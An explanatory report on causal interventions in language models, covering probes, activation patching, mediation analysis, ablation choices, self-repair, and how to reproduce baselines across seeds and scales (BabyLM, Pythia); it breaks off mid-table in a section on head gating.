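# Causal interventions on language model components: methods, evidence and the trade-off with performance

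## Model components and causal questions

In a causal intervention on a language model, researchers change one part of the model, or one element of its training, and measure how the output differs. The aim is to learn what the changed part does. Developers do not decide what each of the millions or billions of numbers inside a language model does. Training on text sets those numbers, and a model can work well without anyone knowing how it gets from a prompt to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the internal steps, and its causal evidence comes from interventions. Some interventions alter a trained model while it processes a prompt, and others repeat a whole training run with one thing changed.

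### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a network that takes in text and scores every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. The rest of the model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it in two steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the steps roughly as follows, leaving out some rescaling operations:

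$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_l + \text{Attention}_l(x_l)$$

$$x_{l+1} = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several parallel attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, passes the result through learned matrices and adds it to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

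After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

Researchers ran many of the early experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (144 in total) and about 117 million parameters. Newer models are far larger and often use different MLP layers and position encodings, but the residual stream works the same way.

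Interventions are practical because the final vector is the sum of the starting embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer. A researcher can remove or replace one term and let the later layers run on the result. In the rest of this report, a component is any part that a researcher can change separately in this way: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a single direction in the space of activations. A component's activation is the vector of numbers it produces on a given input.

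### Observation and its limits

The easiest way to study a component is to record its activations and look for patterns. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as the tense of the main verb, from the activations. If the probe scores well, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a case where that conclusion does not follow. They trained sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was constant and could not help with the task. They trained a second set on the same amount of unfiltered data. With one type of encoder, the probe recovered tense nearly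 as well after the filtered training (82.8% accuracy) as after the unfiltered training (82.9%), where guessing gives 50%.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started from. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64% and was still about the same for both kinds of training. The team also tried an artificial task on strings of letters, where the right answer depended only on the first letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

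These encoders were older designs than the transformer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same problem occurs in a transformer, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features. Then they removed features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing random features flipped 1% of answers. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6%. Removing features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed.

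The 27% figure is optimistic. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. So the probe's features were a much better guide than random ones to what the model uses, but not reliable enough to make the intervention unnecessary.

A probe can go wrong in several ways. It may pick up something that only correlates with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Or the information may be present but not used by any later layer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe weights it heavily but it has almost no causal role.

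Inspecting attention weights has a similar problem. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the prediction, and others in which heads with high attention weights could be removed with almost no loss in performance. Observation is still a good way to find candidates for intervention. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a model can hardly rely on information that is not there.

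### What an intervention measures

An intervention sets part of a model to a chosen value and leaves the rest to run as usual. The standard notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes $\text{do}(c = v)$ for the act of forcing a variable $c$ to the value $v$. Let $M$ be some measured output of the model. The effect of setting component $c$ to $v$ is then

$$M(\text{do}(c = v)) - M$$

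where the plain $M$ comes from the unmodified model on the same prompt.

The intervention $\text{do}(c = v)$ sets component $c$ to $v$ while keeping the prompt and everything the model computed before $c$ fixed. Collecting prompts on which $c$ happens to equal $v$ does not isolate the effect of $c$ in this way. For example, suppose a head is very active whenever a name appears twice. Prompts with repeated names differ from other prompts in many ways, and any of those could explain a difference in the output.

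Causal questions are unusually convenient to study in language models because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A doctor, by contrast, can never see what would have happened to the same patient on a different drug. The researcher can therefore compute the effect on one prompt directly, without statistical estimation. The effect may not hold on other prompts, so researchers usually average over many.

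Ablation sets $v$ to a value that carries no information about the current input, while activation patching sets it to the activation from a run on another input.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of $M$. The most common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next token is "Mary" and the natural mistake is "John". If their logits are, say, 15 and 12, the logit difference is 3. Under softmax, the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so "Mary" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as "John". If an intervention lowers the difference to 1, its effect is −2.

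In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 prompts of this type. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two main reasons to measure the logit difference between the names rather than the probability of "Mary". First, a component that makes all names more likely raises the probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference unchanged, which is what this task calls for. Second, components add vectors to the residual stream, and an addition to the stream is close to an addition to the logit difference (the rescaling before the final matrix makes this approximate). In contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40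 to a probability, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls. If a model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer, "John", almost any damage that pushes it towards random guessing will look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

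### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention can also target the prompt, in which case researchers ask how much of the resulting change passes through a given component. The idea comes from medicine, where a drug may act on a disease and also cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Researchers then need to work out how much of the outcome is due to the drug by itself and how much to the aspirin.

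James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" in 1992. Pearl adopted the definition under the name "natural direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, and worked out the theory in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Vig and colleagues later applied the method, causal mediation analysis, to language models by treating a neuron or an attention head as the mediator, the intermediate variable through which a cause affects an outcome.

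Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the changed prompt, and $c(x)$ the activation of component $c$ on prompt $x$. Written as plain differences, the effects are:

- Total effect: $M(x') - M(x)$. Change the prompt and let everything respond.
- Indirect effect through $c$: $M(x; \text{do}(c = c(x'))) - M(x)$. Keep the original prompt, but give $c$ the activation it would have had on the changed one.
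- Direct effect: $M(x'; \text{do}(c = c(x))) - M(x)$. Change the prompt, but hold $c$ at its original activation.

"Direct" here covers every route that avoids $c$, including routes through dozens of other components. Some later work, including that of Wang and colleagues, uses "direct" much more narrowly, for a head's influence on the logits that does not pass through other heads.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio because the raw ratios vary widely between prompts. The total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The same change is easier to read as a difference in logits, with "he" minus "she"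 rising from about −2.0 to about 2.6, a total effect of roughly 4.6.

They then measured indirect effects component by component. On one set of prompts about pronouns, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them, and most of those 10 were in the middle layers. A copy of the model with random weights had almost no total effect, so the bias came from training. These results are about small models from 2019 and are now mostly useful as a template for later experiments.

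In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did in GPT-2 as well, and called this surprising, since a transformer is far from linear. This isn't guaranteed, and two heads are enough to make the sum differ from the total.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the component loses its information and everything else stays intact. It is sufficient if restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back in a run where it had failed. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that a component can meet either condition without meeting the other.

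Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can both help carry the name "Mary" to the end of the prompt. Let $M$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Both heads carry the name in the clean run, which uses the normal prompt, but neither does in the corrupted run, which uses a matched prompt with the crucial fact changed. The heads could be wired as an OR, where either is enough for the right answer, or as an AND, where both are needed.

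| Wiring | $M$ in the clean run | $M$ after removing A from the clean run | $M$ in the corrupted run | $M$ after restoring A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under OR, removing A changes nothing because B alone is enough. A researcher who removes heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither head matters. Under AND, restoring A changes nothing because B is still missing, so a researcher who only restores heads one at a time would make the same mistake. With the corrupted prompt as $x$ and the clean prompt as $x'$, the total effect is 1 in both wirings. The direct and indirect effects relative to A are both 1 under OR, so they sum to 2, and both 0 under AND.

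Real models contain both OR and AND patterns. Wang and colleagues found something close to an OR in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the right name to the output only after the researchers disable the heads that normally do it. An AND arises whenever a later head needs what an earlier head supplies in order to work.

Sufficiency tests can also miss necessary components in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing from the prompt. Removing either component from the clean run breaks the answer, so the removal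 experiment identifies both.

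## Why a causal study reproduces a baseline instead of trying to beat it

Any error in the baseline, the unmodified model in a comparison, carries over into the measured effect. If the baseline score is 2 points too low, the effect is off by 2 points. For an intervention on a trained model, measuring the baseline takes only one more run of the same prompt. For a change to training, it takes at least one more training run, and usually several.

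### Two research aims

Many machine learning researchers want the best score on a benchmark. They can change the architecture, data and training schedule together and keep whatever helps, without knowing which change improved the score. In a causal study, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same and use the score to measure the effect of that change, so a 3-point drop is as informative as a 3-point gain.

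The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, aims both to optimise training on a fixed data budget and to learn which factors let children acquire language so efficiently (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, a little more than a child hears by the age of 13, or on at most 10 million in a smaller track.

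Developers can beat a baseline without learning which change made the difference, as happened with the 2024 BabyLM winner. GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 on the text tests of the 100-million-word track, against 64.8 for the best baseline (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). Its developers had merged two training objectives, added gates to the attention heads and reweighted the connections between layers. They also drew only a third of their training text from the BabyLM corpus (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). Because the entry combined all these changes, nobody can attribute the 10.9-point gap to any one of them.

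### Models, recipes and analyses

Researchers use "reproducing a baseline" to mean three different things. The one that takes the fewest resources is reusing a released model by downloading its trained weights. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) did this in *BabyLM's First Constructions* with models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge. They ran causal interventions on existing entries, rather than training a new one, to see whether the models had learned constructions, which are pairings of a form with a meaning. They found that the models represent a wide range of constructions, and that models with better representations of constructions score higher on the BabyLM benchmarks. They rightly call the second finding correlational, since the entries differ from one another in many ways.

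Researchers can also reproduce a baseline by repeating its training recipe (the data, architecture, optimiser settings and number of steps). This produces a new model with different weights, so they check whether its score falls in the expected range. Published recipes often omit details. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), a BabyLM entry, describes a team that could not fully reproduce the organisers' baseline, particularly their text preparation. The team trained its own baseline on the organisers' corpus and compared it with the same architecture trained on the team's corpus, using one learning rate throughout and two runs per condition. The team could no longer compare its results with the published score, but it could compare the two conditions with each other, which matters more for a causal question.

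Researchers can also use a baseline to repeat an earlier analysis before altering anything. Someone planning to remove heads from GPT-2 small can first check that the unmodified model gives the average logit difference that Wang and colleagues reported for their name prompts. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the prompts or the code. Mueller and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they rechecked the 2024 entries. Many entrants had reported 60% to 70% on EWoK, a two-choice test of world knowledge on which guessing gives 50%. The evaluation software always chose the same label when the two options were equally probable, which probably inflated the scores. Once the organisers broke ties at random, most models scored between 50% and 60%.

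### Matched arms and seeds

A retraining experiment has two arms, the baseline runs and the modified runs. Each run depends on a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds will get somewhat different scores.

Take an invented example. A researcher wants to know whether adding a gate to every attention head changes a model's accuracy on a grammar test. She trains five seeds in each arm. The baseline runs average 70.0% and the gated runs 70.5%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.5 points in both arms. For $n$ seeds per arm and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

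$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.32$$

With five seeds per arm, a difference has to exceed about 2.3 standard errors, or 0.73 points, to be significant at the 5% level. The observed difference of 0.5 points falls short. The gate may still have an effect, but the experiment is too small to detect it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect would have to be about 1 point with five seeds per arm, or about 0.45 points with twenty.

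Suppose she tries four learning rates, which set the size of each training update, on the gated model only and reports the best result, an average of 71.5%. That looks like a gain of 1.5 points over the old baseline. A colleague then tries the same four learning rates on the baseline.

| Invented scores | Original learning rate | Best of four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 | 71.2 |
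| Gated | 70.5 | 71.5 |

Of the reported 1.5 points, 1.2 come from the learning rate, which helps the baseline too, and only 0.3 from the gate. With more seeds, her original comparison would have given a more precise estimate of the combined effect, but it still would not have separated the gate's effect from the learning rate's.

Choosing the best of several runs also inflates the score, because the best run is partly lucky. If all four learning rates were equally good and she tried each with one seed, the best score would average about one standard deviation, or 0.5 points, above the true mean. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this inflation.

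She could have avoided the confound by using the same recipe for both models, which measures what the gate does under that recipe, or by giving both the same amount of tuning, which compares the best version of each that she could find. Both comparisons are fair, but they can give different answers.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, used a fixed recipe to test 20 versions of a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, counting the baseline and 19 modifications. They trained the baseline with three seeds, and the runs averaged 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% over 12 tests. The standard deviation was 0.21 points, and they treat any claimed gain below about 0.5 points as seed variation.

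Seven of the 19 modifications scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored above that range, and six scored below it. With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%, so the team applied a stricter threshold, and only two of the six gains met it. Even those two are somewhat uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and most modifications had only one run. The best-supported gain came from Softpick, a variant of softmax that sets low attention weights to exactly zero. Its three seeds averaged 0.9 points above the baseline.

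### What has to match

Extra seeds average out randomness, but they do nothing about a systematic difference between the arms. Apart from the change under study, both arms need the same:

- Data and order. Zhao and colleagues cut their corpus into sequences once and used the same shuffle to compare modifications.
- Tokenizer. If one model splits text into longer tokens, it makes fewer and harder predictions per page, so the two average losses per token are not comparable.
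- Training length. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs took 44,000 steps of about a million tokens, and the computation per step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's.
- Optimiser. This includes the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size (how much text goes into each update) and the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero).
- Evaluation. Both arms need the same test items, prompts and scoring rules, including the rule for ties.

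Some changes prevent an exact match with the baseline. A new tokenizer alters the number of tokens in a corpus, so the two models can train on the same text or take the same number of equal-sized steps, but not both. A new component adds parameters, so the researcher has to decide whether to shrink another part of the model to compensate. Running the comparison both ways is safest.

The choice of score also affects how large a change appears. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, the loss on held-out text rose by only 2.4%, but the average test score fell by 16 points.

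### ELC-BERT and LTG-BERT

ELC-BERT, which won both main tracks of the first BabyLM challenge in 2023, shows how hard it can be to explain a good score. It is a variant of BERT, a Google model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In ELC-BERT, each layer reads a learned weighted sum of all the earlier layers' outputs instead of the ordinary running sum. Its developers built it on LTG-BERT, which already combined several recent changes to the transformer, and trained it for much longer than other entrants trained their models. *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture* (Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed, 2025) reports that they made more than 2,000 passes through the data in the 10-million-word track, where most teams made about 20. The win could have come from the layer weighting, the LTG-BERT design or the extra training.

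Some of the organisers later trained both architectures with 20 passes through the 100-million-word corpus. The two models tied at 83% on BLiMP, a test in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. LTG-BERT was about a point ahead on two other benchmarks, and ELC-BERT did better on a fourth. Loáiciga and colleagues recount that both models were 2 to 3 points less accurate than in the long training runs. So the layer weighting seems to have added little, and the long training accounted for part of the lead. The comparison doesn't show which of LTG-BERT's own changes matter.

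Mueller and colleagues gave this result as their reason for making LTG-BERT, the simpler model, a baseline for the 2024 challenge. It was still hard to reproduce. With the original code, the loss spiked during training. The organisers switched to another implementation, but training remained less stable than with other architectures. Among the 2024 entries, LTG-BERT had the highest individual scores and the largest spread in scores. A researcher who uses it as a baseline will need to run more seeds than with a more stable model.

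Loáiciga and colleagues reran ELC-BERT in the 10-million-word track with smaller batches and, in most runs, much shorter training. They concluded that its advantage mostly disappears without the extra training time, but their results don't support that very well. All their runs scored between 44% and 52% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50% and the original scored 80%. One run matched the original's number of steps and, by adding up the gradients of 16 small batches before each update, its batch size of 8,096. It still scored 49% after 1,736 passes through the data.

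A lack of computation is unlikely to explain that result. The team notes that the original developers used AMD hardware, which handles this summation differently from the team's Nvidia hardware, and that the team did not adjust the learning rate for smaller batches. The team also had no LTG-BERT arm. A rerun must get close to 80% before it can show what the layer weighting contributes.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

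Few academic groups can afford to train many large models, so public suites of matched models are useful. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released one such suite in *Pythia*, with the same data order and a consistent architecture across models. It now runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved from the start of training to the end. Researchers can compare a small model with a large one at the same step, when both have trained on the same text.

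The original suite has only one run per size, so it gives no estimate of seed variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to 50 runs. The hyperparameters, code and source text stayed the same. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, so these runs cannot separate the two effects.

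Most runs of a given size reached similar accuracy, but at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance. If a study used seed 3 as its only baseline, almost any modification could appear to produce a large improvement simply because the modified run avoided these failures.

Models with similar accuracy can also behave differently. On the two science question sets that the team examined most closely, models of the same size trained with different seeds had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5 at the end of training, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers studying components should therefore not assume that a finding from one trained model holds for models trained with other seeds.

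### Whether effects transfer from small or weak baselines

A careful comparison still measures an effect on one particular baseline. That is enough to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John, but it becomes a problem when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about language models in general. On a small or poorly tuned baseline, a modification may fix a fault that better models do not have. For example, a component that stabilizes training will look valuable if the learning rate is too high, but may do nothing at a lower one.

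*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications in a shared codebase, on a model with about 220 million parameters, and many brought no improvement. Narang, Chung and colleagues considered that the modifications might depend on details of the original code or tasks, or might need more tuning. To check the tuning explanation, they tried 25 settings for one modification, and 23 still underperformed, according to Zhao and colleagues.

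Those results concern published gains, and researchers tend to publish the modifications that scored well. Some of those scores are partly due to luck, so the gains should shrink when the experiments are repeated. Causal studies that are reported regardless of outcome are less affected by this selection, but their results can still depend on the baseline.

Researchers usually respond by repeating the test at other scales and with other recipes. Zhao and colleagues tested another scale by retraining the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, and three of the modifications failed to train. One was HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that rescale activations. It was one of the two modifications whose gains passed the stricter threshold at the smaller size, but at 3 billion parameters it failed on all three seeds.

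The modifications that finished at 3 billion parameters kept the direction of their effects. Seven that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters did so again, and two clear failures failed again, but the ranking among the seven changed. All seven comparisons rely on a single baseline run at 3 billion parameters, so an unusually low score on that run would have made all seven look better. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the gains, since even the smallest, 0.9 points, was more than four times the standard deviation across seeds at 1.2 billion parameters.

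PolyPythias gives some further support for learning from small models. Measures of how well the models' activations encode grammar and meaning followed very similar paths during training at all five sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, whatever causes them. They also describe ordinary training, and an intervention could still have different effects at different sizes.

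Zhao and colleagues varied the scale but kept one recipe and one corpus, so HybridNorm might train well at 3 billion parameters with other settings. Their shared code could not run the full version of HyperConnections, another modification that failed, so that result is weak evidence about the original design. Narang and colleagues had already recommended trying each modification in several codebases. A general claim becomes much more plausible if an effect keeps its sign across two model sizes and two well-tuned recipes. If the sign flips, the effect depends on something that differed between the settings, and the researcher can vary those differences one at a time.

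## Switching off components in a trained model

Ablation tests a component in a trained model by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. The test is quick, but the measured effect depends heavily on the replacement value and on how later layers respond.

### Choosing the replacement value

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
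| Zero | How does the model do if the component adds nothing? | Also removes whatever the component adds on every prompt |
| Mean over a reference set of prompts | How does it do if the component always gives its average output? | Keeps anything that is constant across the reference set |
| Resampled from another prompt | How does it do if the component responds to the wrong input? | Inserts misleading information, and results vary with the prompt drawn |
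| Optimal constant | How well could the rest of the model do without this component's information? | The researcher has to fit the constant for each task |

For many components, setting the activation to zero removes more than the information it carries. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 10. The later layers' weights were trained with an input of at least 8 from this neuron. Setting the neuron to zero removes the variation between 8 and 10, which carries information about the prompt, and also the constant 8, which carries none. The later layers then receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the drop in performance. Setting the neuron to its mean of 9 instead removes only the variation.

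The effect of replacing an activation with its mean depends on which prompts are averaged. If they all resemble the one about Mary and John, a head whose output indicates that the sentence contains two names will give the same output on each of them, so the mean preserves that signal and the head looks unimportant. Averaging over ordinary text would mostly remove the signal. The mean can also be a value that never occurs in practice. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may average 5. Resampling avoids this by using real activations, but an activation from a sentence about football can contradict everything else the model has computed about Mary and John.

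Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a common scale. They pair a true statement with a matching false one. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner statement's activation minus the original's, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its original value, at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's value, and at $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguishes the two statements. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. An activation of zero then corresponds to $\lambda = -2$ for the true statement and $\lambda = 2$ for the false one. Setting the neuron to zero therefore reverses its signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, which is not what most people mean by switching a neuron off.

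Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which is what an ablation is supposed to measure. Spoofing is the extra damage when the replacement value misleads the later layers. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(f_a(x), f(x)\big)$$

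Here $f(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $f_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss from resampling, for instance, is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

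They compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from the missing information.

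They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a method made for this task, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The reference method isn't ground truth, but zero ablation does look like the outlier. Optimal ablation also has a drawback, because the fitted constant can carry information that helps on every prompt in the task. A component that mainly supplies such information will look unimportant, as it can under mean ablation.

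### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement value, the drop in the output can understate what a component was doing. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. A researcher ablates it and the logit falls by only 0.6, because changes in later components restore 1.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution, which here is

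$$-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$$

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found substantial compensation for ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, averaging over activations from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. When they ablated layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. At middle layers, later components made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues, who had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off activations. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

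Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair that Rushing and Nanda found comes from normalization rather than from other heads or MLP layers. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the ablated head supplied 2 of the right answer's logit of 10, and the divisor falls by 5%, the remaining 8 becomes about 8.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though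 they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation changes the size of the stream most, which is another reason to avoid it.

The rest comes from later components, and it can arise in two quite different ways. A backup head may start to supply the answer when the first head stops. Or a later component may have been pushing against the first head all along and now has less to push against. Either can turn a contribution of 2.0 into a measured drop of 0.6, as in these invented cases:

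| Logits for the right answer | Later component is a backup | Later component is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution in the intact model | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Its contribution after the first head is gone | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Drop from ablating the first head alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drop from ablating the later component alone | 0.3 | −1.4 (a rise) |
| Drop from ablating both | 2.3 | 0.6 |

If a backup takes over when the first head is switched off, the measured loss of 0.6 leaves out most of what that head does in the intact model. But if a counterweight was already cancelling 1.4 of the head's 2.0, then 0.6 is the head's true net contribution.

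McGrath and colleagues saw both patterns. At layer 23 of 32, where the response was easiest to predict, nearly all of it came from MLP layers reducing their effect. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair is a fixed counterweight effect, with no backup switching on. They set one or two key neurons to various values of $\lambda$ in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how 81 later directions responded. Of these, 68 had a reliable linear response, and 52 of the 68 sloped in the direction that counteracts the change. A backup that switches on at some threshold would instead give a flat line followed by a jump. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at values in between fairly well.

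This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence against backups, because a backup whose contribution grows steadily as the first signal fades would have the same slope as a counterweight. The team also chose the 81 directions for their links to words like "true" and "false", so the proportions are little evidence about components in general. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the parts of the repair separately. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same series as GPT-2 small, components outside a known group of suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Some of those components may still be unlabelled counterweights.

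### Ablating suspected backups together

Researchers can ablate a head and its suspected backup together to test whether the backup is hiding the head's role. The best-known case is again GPT-2 small's name task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing these three heads and eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

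Researchers usually don't know in advance which heads are backups, so Gong and colleagues ablate each of the remaining heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already ablated. They then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the invented table, the backup's effect grows from 0.3 to 1.7, while the size of the counterweight's effect shrinks from 1.4 to 0, so the ranking separates them.

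On the name task, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The team then repeated the search after removing other sets of three heads, matched to the original three for damage and depth, and the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to general damage. The top of the ranking contains false positives, and the method only works if the researcher already knows which main heads to remove.

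### Fitting gates to every head at once

Ablating pairs or groups of heads quickly becomes impractical when a model has hundreds of them. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. With the model's weights frozen, it adjusts all the gates together by gradient descent so that the model predicts the answers to a task as well as possible.

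After this first fit, a gate near 1 could mean that the head is essential or that it makes no difference, in which case nothing pushes its gate down. To distinguish these cases, the gates are fitted twice more from the same starting point, once with a small pressure towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once with a small pressure towards 0 (giving $G^-$).

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
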